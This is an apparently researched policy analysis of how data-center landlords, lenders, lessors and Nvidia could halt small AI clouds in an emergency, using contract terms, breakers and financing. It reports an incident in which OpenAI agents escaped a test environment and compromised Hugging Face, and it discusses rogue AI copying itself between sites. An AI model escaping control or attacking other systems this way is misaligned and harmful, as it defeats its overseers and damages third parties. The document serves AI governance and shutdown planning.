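# Data-center landlords, hardware lessors, GPU-backed lenders and chip vendors as means of halting small AI clouds

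## The firms behind a small AI cloud

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI accelerators, the specialized chips, usually Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), on which developers train and run AI models. The term excludes large general-purpose clouds, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which rent out GPUs among many other things. A typical neocloud rents space in another company's building, borrows against its chips or leases them, and runs the chip vendor's software under license. The companies on the other side of those contracts are its upstream firms: landlords, hardware lessors, lenders, guarantors and vendors.

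If an emergency required AI computing to stop, a government could contact the few giant clouds directly. Small operators are far more numerous and harder to find, but a single landlord or lender may serve many of them. Whether a government could halt small clouds through these firms depends on contract terms, property and bankruptcy law, who controls the electrical panels, and whether the firms would cooperate with their own money at stake.

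Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, date the word "neocloud" to October 2024 and count 209 providers. That month, *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball 2024), also from SemiAnalysis, described a new kind of cloud company focused on GPU rental. The category's boundaries are a little unclear. The consultancy Analysys Mason's *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* covers Vast.ai but classes it as a marketplace, and covers Vultr but notes that it also sells traditional cloud computing. Marketplaces matter for a halt because one that owns no chips has no chip lender to pressure. The lenders instead finance the many separate owners who list their machines there.

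### From purchase to rented hour

Most public figures about neoclouds are based on the Nvidia H100 GPU. Nvidia supplies H100s to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which mounts eight in each server and assembles the servers into racks. Patel and Nishball advise running the whole cluster hot at the factory for three to four weeks to weed out weak parts. The racks then go to a colocation landlord, a firm that supplies space, power, cooling and physical security to customers who install their own computers. Installation takes about two more weeks.

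From then on the operator rarely needs to touch the machine, because staff can monitor temperatures and restart the server remotely through a small separate controller with its own network. The server itself needs Nvidia's drivers, without which the operating system cannot use the GPUs, and another Nvidia package that lets the eight GPUs exchange data directly. Clusters that use Nvidia's InfiniBand networking may also need its network-management software, which Nvidia licenses per connection, so 1,024 GPUs require 1,024 licenses. Patel and Nishball treat that software as compulsory above 2,048 GPUs and advisable below, where a free alternative exists. The scheduler, which assigns customers' jobs to servers, is usually SLURM or Kubernetes. Both are open source, so no vendor can withdraw the operator's license to use them.

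A customer then logs in and starts work, normally with the whole server to itself. By May 2026, renting one H100 on a one-year contract cost about $2.65 an hour, according to a SemiAnalysis index cited in *Neoclouds* (2026), a Measured AI newsletter analysis.

Someone has to pay for the chip years before renting it out by the hour earns back its price. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes a three-way dependence: lenders want a customer contract, customers want financing, and data-center landlords want both before they commit space. If the customer is a company with a strong credit rating, lenders advance 70 to 80% of the value of the GPUs. They size the loan so that the project's cash flow is at least 1.3 times the interest and principal due.

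A neocloud without such a customer may find a guarantor, a stronger company that promises to cover its rent, its debt or its unsold capacity. Nvidia runs a program of this kind. It typically commits for six years to buy the neocloud's unsold GPU time at pre-agreed prices, and it takes a share of the revenue above that floor. Measured AI describes a large Texas lease in which the landlord, Ionic Digital, rents to a subsidiary of the neocloud Nscale. Nvidia guarantees the first five years of rent up to $860.3 million, and Microsoft, the customer, may step into the lease within 30 days if Nscale becomes insolvent. Microsoft's right is meant to keep the computers running, so a halt would defeat its purpose.

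### An example operator

The example used here is an invented operator with 2,048 H100s in 256 servers, which draw about 3 megawatts in rented space in a building shared with other tenants. Half the GPUs belong to a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold chips and the debt on them, and were financed with a loan. A hardware lessor owns the other half and rents them to the operator for a fixed term. Everything runs on Nvidia software.

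The size is realistic. Patel and Nishball found in 2024 that most neocloud clusters then being installed had 2,048 GPUs or fewer. At their prices of $283,000 to $318,000 per server, excluding storage, the cluster would cost $72 million to $81 million. A loan for 70 to 80% of the cost of half the cluster would be between $25 million and $33 million, assuming the operator has a customer or guarantor whose credit satisfies the lender. If every GPU rents at $2.65 an hour, the operator takes in about $130,000 a day and would lose roughly that amount for each day of a halt.

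WhiteFiber, a small listed company, is a real example of this arrangement. WhiteFiber (2026) reported that its Icelandic subsidiary had taken a bank loan of up to $20 million, secured by the subsidiary's shares and GPU servers. WhiteFiber's cloud business also pays for data-center and GPU-server leases, so the company has obligations to a landlord, a lessor and a lender.

Each of these relationships rests on a different kind of contract. A secured loan gives the lender a claim on named property, the collateral. The borrower owns and uses the property, but the lender may take and sell it if the borrower fails to keep up its payments. Under a lease, the lessor keeps title to the chips, or the landlord to the building, and sells the use of them for a period. A license grants less than a lease, only permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid, such as running a piece of software.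 Space can be licensed too. WhiteFiber is also a landlord, and Measured AI describes WhiteFiber's ten-year agreement to house Nscale's machines in North Carolina as a license rather than a lease.

A lender or lessor can generally take equipment only after a default, which is a failure to keep a contractual promise. Loans and leases list the failures that count, called events of default, and the usual ones are missed payments and insolvency. An operator that pays on time does not default merely because an AI emergency has begun somewhere else.

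Each upstream firm has a different connection to the cloud's 2,048 GPUs. The landlord has physical access to all of them but owns none. The lender has a claim on 1,024 and the lessor owns the other 1,024, but neither has its own staff in the building. Nvidia's software runs on every GPU.

### What an AI halt would stop

An AI halt is an enforced stop of some or all AI computing, ordered or agreed because of an emergency. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the term differently in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They reserve "Halt" for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, possibly lasting decades, and call the technical, legal and institutional machinery behind it an "Off Switch". Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) discuss something closer to an emergency halt in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Their examples are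 a data center running a rogue autonomous AI and one from which someone is conducting a large cyberattack. They consider shutdown fairly straightforward as long as the AI remains inside data centers, though finding out which hardware it is running on may be very difficult or effectively impossible.

People who speak of "shutting down" a cloud can mean at least four things.

| Outcome | At the example operator | What keeps running | Who can do it |
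|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping one customer's job | Staff close one account or end one workload | Every other customer's work | The operator |
| Stopping all AI work at the operator | All 256 servers stop | The building and its other tenants | The operator, or a landlord able to isolate its racks |
| Cutting power to the site | The whole building loses supply | Copies of the same models elsewhere | The landlord or the electric utility |
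| Removing hardware | Crews disconnect servers and truck them away | Chips on which the removing firm has no claim | The lessor or lender, once the landlord lets them in |

These ways of halting a small AI cloud differ in how easily they can be undone. A stopped job can restart within minutes, while a removed cluster takes weeks to reinstall. They differ even more in precision. Only the operator can tell one customer from another, so the upstream firms' measures are less precise. The less precise controls are also the ones ready for use. Barnett and colleagues rate controls at the level of the data center, including chip kill-switches, as free of technological hurdles, but rate controls built into the chips or exercised through software as lacking even working prototypes.

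A narrow order can lead to a broad shutdown when the firm receiving it cannot single out the intended target. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A landlord ordered to stop one dangerous workload would find it even harder to comply narrowly, because it cannot see workloads at all.

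### One step up the supply chain

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argued that companies selling computing power could serve as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks check their customers for money laundering and airlines refuse boarding. They gave these providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by limiting or cutting off access. They wrote that providers could readily revoke a customer's account, and often did, but could not yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

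Their proposal concentrated on frontier developers, who needed very large clusters from a small number of providers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) extends the intermediary argument to inference, the running of finished models. Ansari warns that rules that work only through the largest clouds would miss much of the use of openly released models. An emergency involving copies of such a model could easily involve small clouds.

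The intermediaries Heim and colleagues had in mind "own and operate data centers" and control the machines both physically and through software. In a neocloud, the operator controls the software, the landlord controls the building and its power, and another company may own the chips. Upstream firms might be able to enforce a halt, but they mostly could not verify what the machines are being used for. A lender sees payments, and a landlord sees little more than power draw, which does not show whether a job is dangerous. Upstream enforcement therefore suits a halt that covers everything at a site much better than one aimed at a single model.

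Perez proposes emergency authority to order interruption "at the infrastructure layer", having surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding duties to stop in only seven. For the firms behind small clouds, the useful evidence is in their contracts, in commercial and bankruptcy law, and in cases where landlords, lenders and vendors have used comparable powers for other reasons.

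### Five premises

The claim that upstream firms could enforce an AI halt on many small operators breaks down into five premises.

1. *Reach.* A few upstream firms stand behind most small operators. This is false if operators spread across hundreds of local landlords and lenders, or own their buildings and chips outright. Gaps matter more than their size suggests, because customers can move work from a halted cloud to one that is still running.

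2. *Right.* Contract or law allows those firms to stop the computing. If their powers begin only at default, and the operator has paid its bills, the premise fails, and a firm that acts anyway is itself in breach.

3. *Means.* The firm can physically or technically carry out the stop. A landlord needs to know which circuits feed which tenant. A lender that has never visited the site needs somebody with a key, and a vendor needs a way to affect software already installed on someone else's machine.

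4. *Will or order.* The firm chooses to act, or a government can compel it. Neither holds if acting exposes the firm to lawsuits and lost income while no statute reaches it. At $130,000 a day, even the example operator would have a claim worth pursuing after a mistaken shutdown.

5. *Speed.* The stop takes effect while it can still help. Notice periods, court hearings and bankruptcy filings can each outlast the danger, and so can plain confusion about whom to stop. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, some 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents.

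All five have to hold for the same firm, or for firms that can direct one another. If the example operator's lender has a right to the chips but can't enter the building, and its landlord can enter but has no right to interrupt a paying tenant, the GPUs keep running. The lessor acting alone could still stop half the cluster. That might end a training run that needed all 2,048 GPUs, but it would do little against a small model that fits on a single server.

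## How many operators upstream firms could reach

The 209 providers that SemiAnalysis counted in 2025 differ greatly in size. *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing VC, lists the GPU-backed loans that neoclouds had announced by September 2026. CoreWeave had $14.2 billion, Fluidstack up to $10 billion, Lambda $1.4 billion, Nebius $775 million and Crusoe $425 million. CoreWeave and Fluidstack account for about nine-tenths of the total. CoreWeave's figure looks too low, since three of its loans described in the same analysis add up to $18.3 billion, but a higher figure would increase the two companies' share.

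Debt is a rough proxy for computing capacity. These figures are lending limits, which may exceed what the companies have drawn, and they leave out anyone who paid cash. Still, they show that reaching most of the computing would not mean reaching most of the operators, since the lenders to those five companies account for most of the announced borrowing but only about 2% of the operators. A government also needs upstream firms least for these five, because it could easily contact them directly. Even Crusoe, the smallest borrower of the five, has borrowed more than twelve times what the example operator would need. Operators of that size, for which upstream control might matter most, are too small to appear on the list.

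### Landlords

A count of providers does not show how many of them rent their buildings. Nishball and colleagues write that a new neocloud can either persuade a data-center company to rent it space or build its own. Nscale's deals in Texas and North Carolina are rentals, as are Fluidstack's ten-year hosting agreements, worth $3.7 billion, with TeraWulf, a Bitcoin miner that already had power and a grid connection.

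*Data centres*, a UK government policy paper updated in March 2026, reports that ten companies earn 80% of the UK data-center industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity. If small AI clouds were spread across British data centers in proportion to capacity, those ten landlords would house about two-thirds of the clouds' computing.

Small AI clouds may not be spread across landlords that way. The British figures cover all kinds of data centers, including those that house ordinary business servers. The landlords in recent neocloud deals include Bitcoin miners and small companies such as WhiteFiber, which may have little in common with the ten largest British firms. The third of British capacity outside those ten firms earns only a fifth of the revenue. Some of that space may be empty, but some is probably cheap, and a small operator could easily end up renting there to save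 money.

Planned UK rules would make the smaller landlords easier to find. Companies running data centers that can supply at least 1 megawatt to computing equipment would have three months to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator. A building that houses the example operator's 3-megawatt cluster would qualify, and Ofcom would have a contact at nearly every site large enough for such a cluster. Registration would not include tenants' names, so Ofcom would still have to ask each landlord which tenants run AI.

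### Lenders

A small group of firms leads the lending to large neoclouds. Blackstone and the fund manager Magnetar co-led CoreWeave's first big GPU loan, of $2.3 billion, in 2023 and a $7.5 billion loan in 2024. Blackstone also anchored CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan in March 2026, which the Japanese bank MUFG helped structure. MUFG led the ten banks that lent to Nebius, Macquarie has lent to both Lambda and Fluidstack, and Upper90 financed Crusoe. A government that contacted Blackstone, Macquarie, MUFG and Upper90 would reach a main lender to each of the five companies.

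However, a lead lender rarely holds the whole loan. Funds run by BlackRock, PIMCO and Carlyle took part in CoreWeave's first such loan, and insurers have bought into later ones. Some borrowing is unsecured, such as the 9.25% notes CoreWeave sold in May 2025, so the lenders have no claim on particular servers.

Small operators face a different lending market. Wing VC reports that a small neocloud without a highly rated customer is quoted interest rates 8 to 9 percentage points above the benchmark dollar rate, while CoreWeave paid 2.25 points above it on its 2026 loan. At those rates, a small operator has good reason to avoid borrowing if it can. If it does borrow, its loan may resemble WhiteFiber's $20 million loan in Iceland, which is far too small to interest Blackstone. Together, 200 small operators could have almost 200 different lenders.

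### Nvidia as supplier and investor

Nvidia comes closest to having a connection with every neocloud. In the quarter ending July 26, 2026, it earned $40.3 billion, or 45% of its data-center revenue, from a category it calls "AI clouds, industrial and enterprise". The next quarter's figure was $47.5 billion, or 44%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. Neoclouds' share must be smaller, because the category includes manufacturers and other businesses that buy chips for themselves.

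A chip vendor may not know where all its chips are. Nvidia treats many AI clouds as indirect customers, which buy its products mainly through distributors and server manufacturers. It estimates their purchases from order information, product specifications and its own sales data. These estimates are good enough for financial reporting, but a list for use in an emergency would need addresses, and Nvidia's information will get worse as chips change hands.

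Nvidia also owns shares in some of its customers. Its equity investments totaled $99 billion in July 2026, but only a small part was in neoclouds. Nvidia had invested or agreed to invest a little over $7 billion directly in AI cloud providers, according to a newsletter analysis (Parekh 2026, *AI*). A minority stake gives a shareholder votes and influence, but not the power to order a shutdown.

### What guarantors promise and what they get

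Nvidia supports neoclouds with two main kinds of promise, one of which is a lease guarantee, like the one for Nscale's Texas site. Its lease guarantees for AI clouds had a maximum value of $3.5 billion in July 2026.

The other is its commitment to buy unsold computing time. Nishball and colleagues illustrate it with a newer GPU, the GB300, that rents for $6.75 an hour when Nvidia's guaranteed price is $3.68. The neocloud keeps the first $3.68. If Nvidia takes 40% of the remaining $3.07, it receives $1.23 and the neocloud receives $5.52 in total. If no customer appears, Nvidia pays the $3.68 itself, which covers the neocloud's debt payments but leaves its owners with no profit or a small loss, so neither side wants to use the guarantee. The lender is satisfied because it can rely on Nvidia's credit rating instead of the neocloud's.

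Nvidia's commitments to buy GPU time from AI clouds stood at $36 billion in July 2026, but they give it limited control over the computers. Nvidia reports that the clouds can stop serving it whenever they choose and sell the time to someone who pays more. Nvidia could therefore leave idle only the GPUs whose time it had to buy, which are the ones no other customer wanted.

Nvidia also lacks a lender's rights. "We're not making loans," its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Outside lenders provide the money and hold any claim on the chips. A guarantor that pays a tenant's overdue rent can usually take over the landlord's claim for that money, but only after a default. The guarantor then has a debt to collect, which is of little use in an emergency.

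Google's guarantees differ in that they gave it stakes in the landlords. Google promised to cover $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations to TeraWulf, and in return received warrants, which are rights to buy shares, for about 8% of TeraWulf. A month later it provided $1.4 billion of support in a similar deal with Cipher, another Bitcoin miner, for a stake of about 5.4%. Stakes of that size might persuade the landlords' managers to listen to Google, but they would not let it cut a tenant's power.

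The broadest rights are in a project that involves no neocloud. SB Energy is building a data-center campus in Ohio for OpenAI, and Nvidia has guaranteed part of the lease and power payments. In exchange, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Wing VC adds that the guarantee treats Nvidia's own equipment there as separate property and includes a repossession clause for it. Even these rights, which protect Nvidia's sales and equipment, do not let it stop OpenAI's work because of an emergency.

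A guarantor's leverage comes mainly from an operator's need for its support on future deals. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's support to finance another cluster has a strong reason to listen if Nvidia asks it to pause. But few small operators are likely to be in this position. Nvidia says the capacity program is for selected partners, and the known partners are large. Its commitment to CoreWeave covers $6.3 billion of unsold capacity through 2032. According to Parekh, Nvidia agreed in June 2026 to support the purchase of at least 170,000 GPUs by Firmus, an Australian neocloud. That is about 83 times as many as the example operator has.

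### The $170 billion figure

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* (October 2026) gives a much larger number, which combines the $7 billion of investments with up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments. Figures from Nvidia and Parekh account for the whole $164.5 billion.

| Commitment in mid-2026 | Maximum amount | Who it supports |
|---|---|---|
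| Lease and power guarantees in Ohio | $105 billion | OpenAI |
| Purchases of unsold computing time | $36 billion | Selected AI clouds |
| Data-center leases | $20 billion | Tenants still to be named |
| Lease guarantees | $3.5 billion | Selected AI clouds |

The third row appears to consist of leases that Nvidia signed itself. According to Jon Peddie Research, Kress said the company expects to transfer them to third parties. Until it does, Nvidia is the tenant and has more control over those buildings than any guarantee would give it.

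The total is correct, but the headline overstates how much of it concerns neoclouds. About three-fifths supports OpenAI, through guarantees that take effect only as the Ohio buildings open, starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. Between about $47 billion and $67 billion supports neoclouds, depending on who takes over the leases.

Nvidia's lease guarantees are growing quickly, though. By October 25, the most it could owe under them had reached $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). OpenAI accounted for $105 billion of that. The other $13 billion was for other partners, up from $3.5 billion three months earlier. Nvidia had not yet had to pay anything.

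### The stalled Indonesian loan

Reports in December 2026 of a stalled $3.1 billion loan to Zankore also need some correction. Zankore is an Indonesian neocloud that launched in August with backing from Nvidia, Nokia and the telecom companies Ooredoo and Indosat. *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that Citi, ING, Natixis, Qatar National Bank and United Overseas Bank had agreed to provide the loan.

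The five banks planned to sell parts of the loan to other lenders by the end of October but have not managed to, according to Faisal (2026), *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*, which cites an earlier Bloomberg report. Faisal attributes this to new US export controls and the unfinished terms of Nvidia's promise to buy Zankore's unsold computing time for six years. The promise would cover up to 100 megawatts, about 33 times what the example operator uses. Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (2026) also mentions the unfinished terms and the concern about US rules.

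Doubts about one unfinished contract and a change in US rules were enough to hold up Zankore's financing for a very large cluster, without anyone disconnecting anything. But the delay affects money for chips that Zankore has yet to buy, and such a delay would not affect a cluster already running on a completed loan. A government could discuss Zankore with five banks today, but might have to deal with many more lenders once those banks have resold their shares of the loan.

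### Adding the layers together

If landlords, lenders and guarantors each reach some small operators, together they should reach more than any one of them does alone. The total depends on how many operators they have in common.

Suppose that cooperating landlords house a share *a* of small operators, cooperating lenders and lessors finance a share *b*, and cooperating guarantors support a share *c*. If the three are independent, an operator escapes all of them with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*). The share reached by at least one is then

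1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*).

In an invented example, landlords can reach 50% of operators, lenders and lessors 40%, and guarantors 30%. The share that none of them can reach is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so 79% of operators are within reach of at least one firm.

Having a landlord and having a lender are unlikely to be independent, given how neoclouds raise money. Lenders, customers and landlords each wait for the others to commit, so an operator with one of these relationships tends to have the rest. Conversely, a company rich enough to build its own data center may well have bought its chips outright too.

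A second invented example keeps the same three shares but puts all the relationships in one group of operators. Of 100 small operators, 40 own both their buildings and their chips and have no guarantor. The other 60 include all 50 that rent from cooperating landlords, all 40 that cooperating lenders and lessors finance, and all 30 with guarantors. Even if the relationships are independent within that group, the firms reach only 58 operators, because they cannot reach any of the 40 owners.

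| How the same three shares overlap | Operators reached, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| As little as possible | 100 |
| Independently | 79 |
| Independently, but only among the 60 that are not owners | 58 |
| Completely, so that every financed or guaranteed operator also has a cooperating landlord | 50 |

The same three shares can therefore produce any result from 50% to 100%, and the evidence about how neoclouds raise money suggests a result in the lower half of that range. If the 42 operators missed in the third case were each the size of the example operator, together they would have 10,752 servers.

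The same company can also occupy several layers. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Nvidia as Lambda's investor, supplier and customer, and Lambda borrowed $917 million against its contract with Nvidia. Counting Nvidia's three roles as separate routes to Lambda would count the same company three times. Adding Nvidia to the formula as a supplier would push the result close to 100%, but only by assuming that having sold a chip gives Nvidia a way to stop it.

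Even a correct total would overstate what a halt could achieve, because the formula counts an operator as reached if any one firm is connected to it. Contacting only the example operator's lender would leave half the cluster unaffected.

### Operators outside every layer

An operator that builds its own data center has no landlord, but it still depends on an electric utility and may have a lender. Nishball and colleagues found that renting space can be hard even for neoclouds with Nvidia's support, some of which may have to build instead. Self-built sites might also be missing from Ofcom's register. Under the UK plans, the threshold for coverage is 10 megawatts instead of 1 for a data center that serves only its owner's IT needs. It is unclear whether a neocloud's own building would qualify for the higher threshold, since its machines serve paying customers.

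Other operators get their financing from customers, so no lender has a claim on their chips. Demand for GPUs was so strong in mid-2026 that some neoclouds asked customers to pay up to 100% of a contract in advance, which can cover the whole cost of a cluster. An operator financed this way owes its customers computing time.

Lenders will lose their hold over many more operators as those operators repay their loans. Lenders design GPU loans to be paid off before the chips become obsolete. Lambda's August 2026 loan runs to 2030. The lender's claim ends with the last payment, but the chips may work for years afterward. Nvidia's commitments to buy unsold computing time also usually end after six years. The hardware that upstream firms can reach is therefore mostly the newest and most powerful. That helps with stopping a large training run, but older chips can still run finished models.

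Some of those older chips will be resold, and the first lender may not know who bought them. The broadest public record cited by Wing VC covers 10,911 used data-center GPUs sold over three years for $26.3 million, or about $2,400 each. A new H100 server sold for $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU in 2024, so most of the used GPUs were probably old or modest models. The record excludes private sales. The resale market could grow quickly from 2027, when the first big wave of neocloud contracts starts to expire.

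Finally, some operators rent from landlords as small as they are. A data center just under the UK's 1-megawatt threshold would not have to register. At the example operator's rate of power use, it could hold about 680 H100s in 85 servers, each of which could run its own copy of a small model.

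## What a data-center landlord can shut off

A landlord could stop a neocloud's machines by cutting off electricity or cooling, disconnecting network cables, or blocking entry to the building. This is physically fairly easy in most buildings. It is less clear that the landlord would have the right to do it, because the contracts deal mainly with unpaid bills, illegal use and fire hazards.

### Breakers, cooling, cables and doors

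Utility power in a shared data hall passes through batteries backed by generators to power distribution units, which split it into circuits for individual racks. The landlord usually controls all of this equipment. The UK environment department's contract with the colocation company Global Switch, which covered space for eight racks in London, set the handover point at the outgoing circuits of the power distribution unit. Opening the breaker on one of those circuits cuts power to one rack and leaves the neighboring racks running.

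Cutting power further upstream would affect other tenants and might not work. If staff disconnected the utility supply, the batteries and generators would take over. Many customers also pay for a second circuit to each rack. Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, runs the two circuits from different parts of its electrical system, so its staff would have to open both breakers to cut power to the rack.

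If each rack holds four of the example operator's 256 servers and has two circuits, the landlord would need to open 128 breakers. A small crew with an accurate list of circuits could probably do that within an hour, and much faster if the cluster has its own power distribution units, each with a main switch. Other tenants would not be affected unless a circuit was mislabeled.

Turning off the cooling is a poor way to stop one tenant in a shared hall. All the tenants' servers draw in the same room air, which Equinix promises to keep within a temperature range, so everyone's equipment would heat up. A landlord that supplies liquid cooling through separate pipes could shut off one tenant's supply, but the GPUs would stop only once they got too hot. Opening the tenant's breakers is quicker and less likely to damage the GPUs.

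The landlord can also disconnect the network. A cross-connect is a link, usually a cable, from a customer's racks to a telecom carrier or another customer in the building. Without its cross-connects, the example operator could no longer serve customers, and a model running there could not copy itself to another site. But the GPUs would keep running, and a training job with its data stored on site could continue. The operator would also lose remote access to its servers, so a landlord that wanted the operator's help would do better to leave the network up until the operator had shut the servers down.

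Locking the doors would prevent staff from reconnecting equipment after the power went off, but it would not by itself stop the cloud from running, because the operator manages its servers remotely.

In a building with one tenant, the landlord can shut off equipment without affecting other tenants. The lease attached to Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) gives CoreWeave six data halls of 25 megawatts each, and each hall could hold eight clusters the size of the example operator's. The landlord, a subsidiary of Applied Digital, maintains the power distribution units, backup power, liquid cooling and access controls. Each hall has its own power distribution units, so the landlord should be able to shut off one hall at a time. Connections to outside carriers go through two "meet-me rooms", so the landlord could disconnect all six halls (150 megawatts) from outside networks in those two rooms.

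Landlords have the least control where the tenant runs the electrical equipment and buys power directly from the utility. The landlord may then control little more than the land and the gate, and the utility becomes the more useful firm to contact. CoreWeave could move partway toward this arrangement, because its lease lets it take over the landlord's electricity contract if the utility agrees. The landlord may not interfere with the contract after that.

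### License or lease

A landlord who wants to remove a tenant before its lease ends usually has to win an eviction case, although some US states let landlords lock out a business that has not paid its rent. A company that granted only a license to use the space can usually withdraw it without an eviction order. If it does so wrongly, the customer's usual remedy is money for breach of contract.

Colocation companies generally grant licenses. Under Equinix's terms, the customer receives no lease or other property interest, and Centersquare's *Master Services Agreement* (2024) grants "a license to utilize space and power". The example operator, which rents part of a shared building, would probably have a license too. CoreWeave has a true lease, in which the landlord promises not to hinder its permitted use of the halls. Switching off the power would break that promise even if CoreWeave's staff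 could still enter.

A license makes a lockout easier, but the dispute can still go to court. Courts may treat an agreement as a lease if the customer controls the space in practice, whatever the document is called. Some landlords plan for this. Logix (2019) requires customers who stay too long to accept removal by the company and also, "if required", an eviction order.

A customer can also ask a judge to reverse a lockout while the contract dispute continues. In March 2025 a Delaware court temporarily barred Mawson, which hosts Bitcoin-mining computers for other companies, from using or blocking access to more than 20,000 of a customer's machines at a site in Pennsylvania. The dispute involved a $17,000 interest fee and the customer's plans to move elsewhere, according to Law360's *Host Co. Can’t Force Bitcoin Miner From Pa. Property, For Now* (2025).

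### What the standard colocation terms allow

Equinix's terms for US state and local governments show how a large landlord divides its powers. Private customers sign different documents, described in Equinix's *Universal Terms Framework*, and large customers may negotiate changes. Further grounds for action appear in Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), which applies to all customers, and in the terms on sanctions and export controls that Equinix (2020) signed with Transport for London.

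| Ground | Time the customer gets | What Equinix may do |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 10 days after notice, or none after two late payments in six months | Suspend service, deny access and refuse to release equipment |
| Threat to safety, or interference with the building or other customers | At most one hour to stop, propose an acceptable plan or let Equinix act | Take reasonable steps, including suspension |
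| Another serious breach of contract | 30 days, and up to 30 more if the problem takes longer to fix | End the order for space or services |
| Insolvency | None | End the order, unless bankruptcy law prevents it |
| Violation of the use policy | None specified | Suspend or end service |
| Breach of sanctions or export rules | None | End the contract |

The safety rule is the fastest one that clearly applies to physical hazards. Under it, Equinix must contact the customer promptly, and restore service promptly once it is reasonably satisfied that the problem is over. If the customer does nothing for five days, or causes more than three such problems in a year, Equinix may end the whole agreement.

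Some landlords can also cut power to a customer that uses too much of it. Verizon, which resells space in Equinix buildings, gives customers 72 hours to reduce their use before it may charge double or suspend power (Verizon, 2024). 11:11 Systems may limit power or suspend service without liability if a customer doesn't fix the problem promptly (11:11 Systems, 2024). These clauses confirm that landlords expect to be able to cut off individual customers, but they don't apply to an operator that stays within its power limit.

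The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Digital Realty, another large colocation company, covers much the same conduct as Equinix's. It bans hacking, data theft, distributing harmful software, breaching export controls and other violations of law, and it allows suspension without specifying a notice period. Digital Realty can change the policy at any time by posting a new version, so in theory it could add a ban on dangerous AI, but the customer's signed agreement would prevail wherever the two conflicted.

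### What an outage costs the landlord

Colocation companies promise almost continuous power but limit what they pay if they fail to provide it. Equinix promises customers with two circuits less than 26 seconds without power per rack in a month, and those with one circuit less than four minutes. If an outage lasts longer, Equinix credits the customer one-thirtieth of the monthly power charge for the affected racks, plus another thirtieth for every full hour beyond the limit. The credit is capped at a full month's charge, which it reaches after 29 hours.

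In a three-day halt, the example operator would lose about $390,000 in sales and receive a credit of no more than one month's fee. Equinix's government terms make credits the only remedy for missing the uptime targets. However, an operator could argue that deliberately switching off a paying customer is a breach of contract rather than a missed target. The terms have no general cap on damages, only specific caps for one-time charges and for work that Equinix's technicians do for the customer.

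Digital Realty's *Colocation Service Availability Metric* likewise bases its credits on the monthly fee for space and power, and customers need two power feeds to qualify for its redundant-power guarantee. Another Digital Realty service document gives no credit for outages related to a breach of the company's use policy. An operator that lost power because it was suspected of running a dangerous model would therefore have to dispute the suspicion even to get its credit.

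### What the CoreWeave lease allows

The CoreWeave lease gives the landlord much less room to act. The published text contains no right to suspend power. CoreWeave defaults if it fails to pay after written notice, or if it breaks another promise and does not fix the problem in time. If the problem can't reasonably be fixed in time, CoreWeave avoids default by starting the fix promptly and continuing diligently. Breaking a building rule can count as a default only if the rule is one of seven labeled critical to operations. After a default, the landlord can use the remedies the law provides, including ending the lease.

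In the public filing, the companies redacted the cure periods and liability caps and omitted the schedule on service interruptions. The filing does show that neither side can recover lost profit or income from the other. If the landlord wrongly stopped CoreWeave's machines, CoreWeave could not recover what would be the largest part of its loss, though it could still ask a court to order the power back on.

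The lease also limits the landlord's political activity. Without CoreWeave's consent, the landlord may not take any action that results in a law restricting the building's use as a data center, or in a reduction of the electricity the landlord has to supply. A landlord that successfully campaigned for a power to halt AI computing could be in breach.

An operator as small as the one in the example would have less bargaining power than CoreWeave, so its contract would probably look more like Equinix's. Landlords may therefore have more contractual freedom to stop small operators than large ones.

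### Whether a dangerous AI is a ground for suspension

If the example operator's landlord hears that a customer may be running a dangerous AI on the cluster, the landlord probably has no evidence of its own. Equinix does not manage or monitor its customers' equipment, and its use policy allows it to investigate suspected violations but does not require it to look for them.

Whether a data-center landlord can shut off service depends on what the AI is doing. If it is breaking into other companies' computers, both Equinix and Digital Realty can suspend the operator for hacking, even if one of the operator's customers started the job. Equinix holds each customer responsible for everyone who uses Equinix's services through that customer, and Digital Realty has a similar rule.

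A model that could be dangerous but has not yet done anything is a harder case. Equinix's use policy bans storing or processing information that "poses a threat to the public". Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are information, so this clause fits the case better than any other in these contracts. The policy also covers anything that Equinix alone judges to be bad for its business or reputation, which could include housing a notorious AI. Nobody wrote these words with AI in mind, and the examples that follow are things like spam, piracy and viruses. Equinix may suspend service only if a user violates the policy, though it may investigate a suspected violation.

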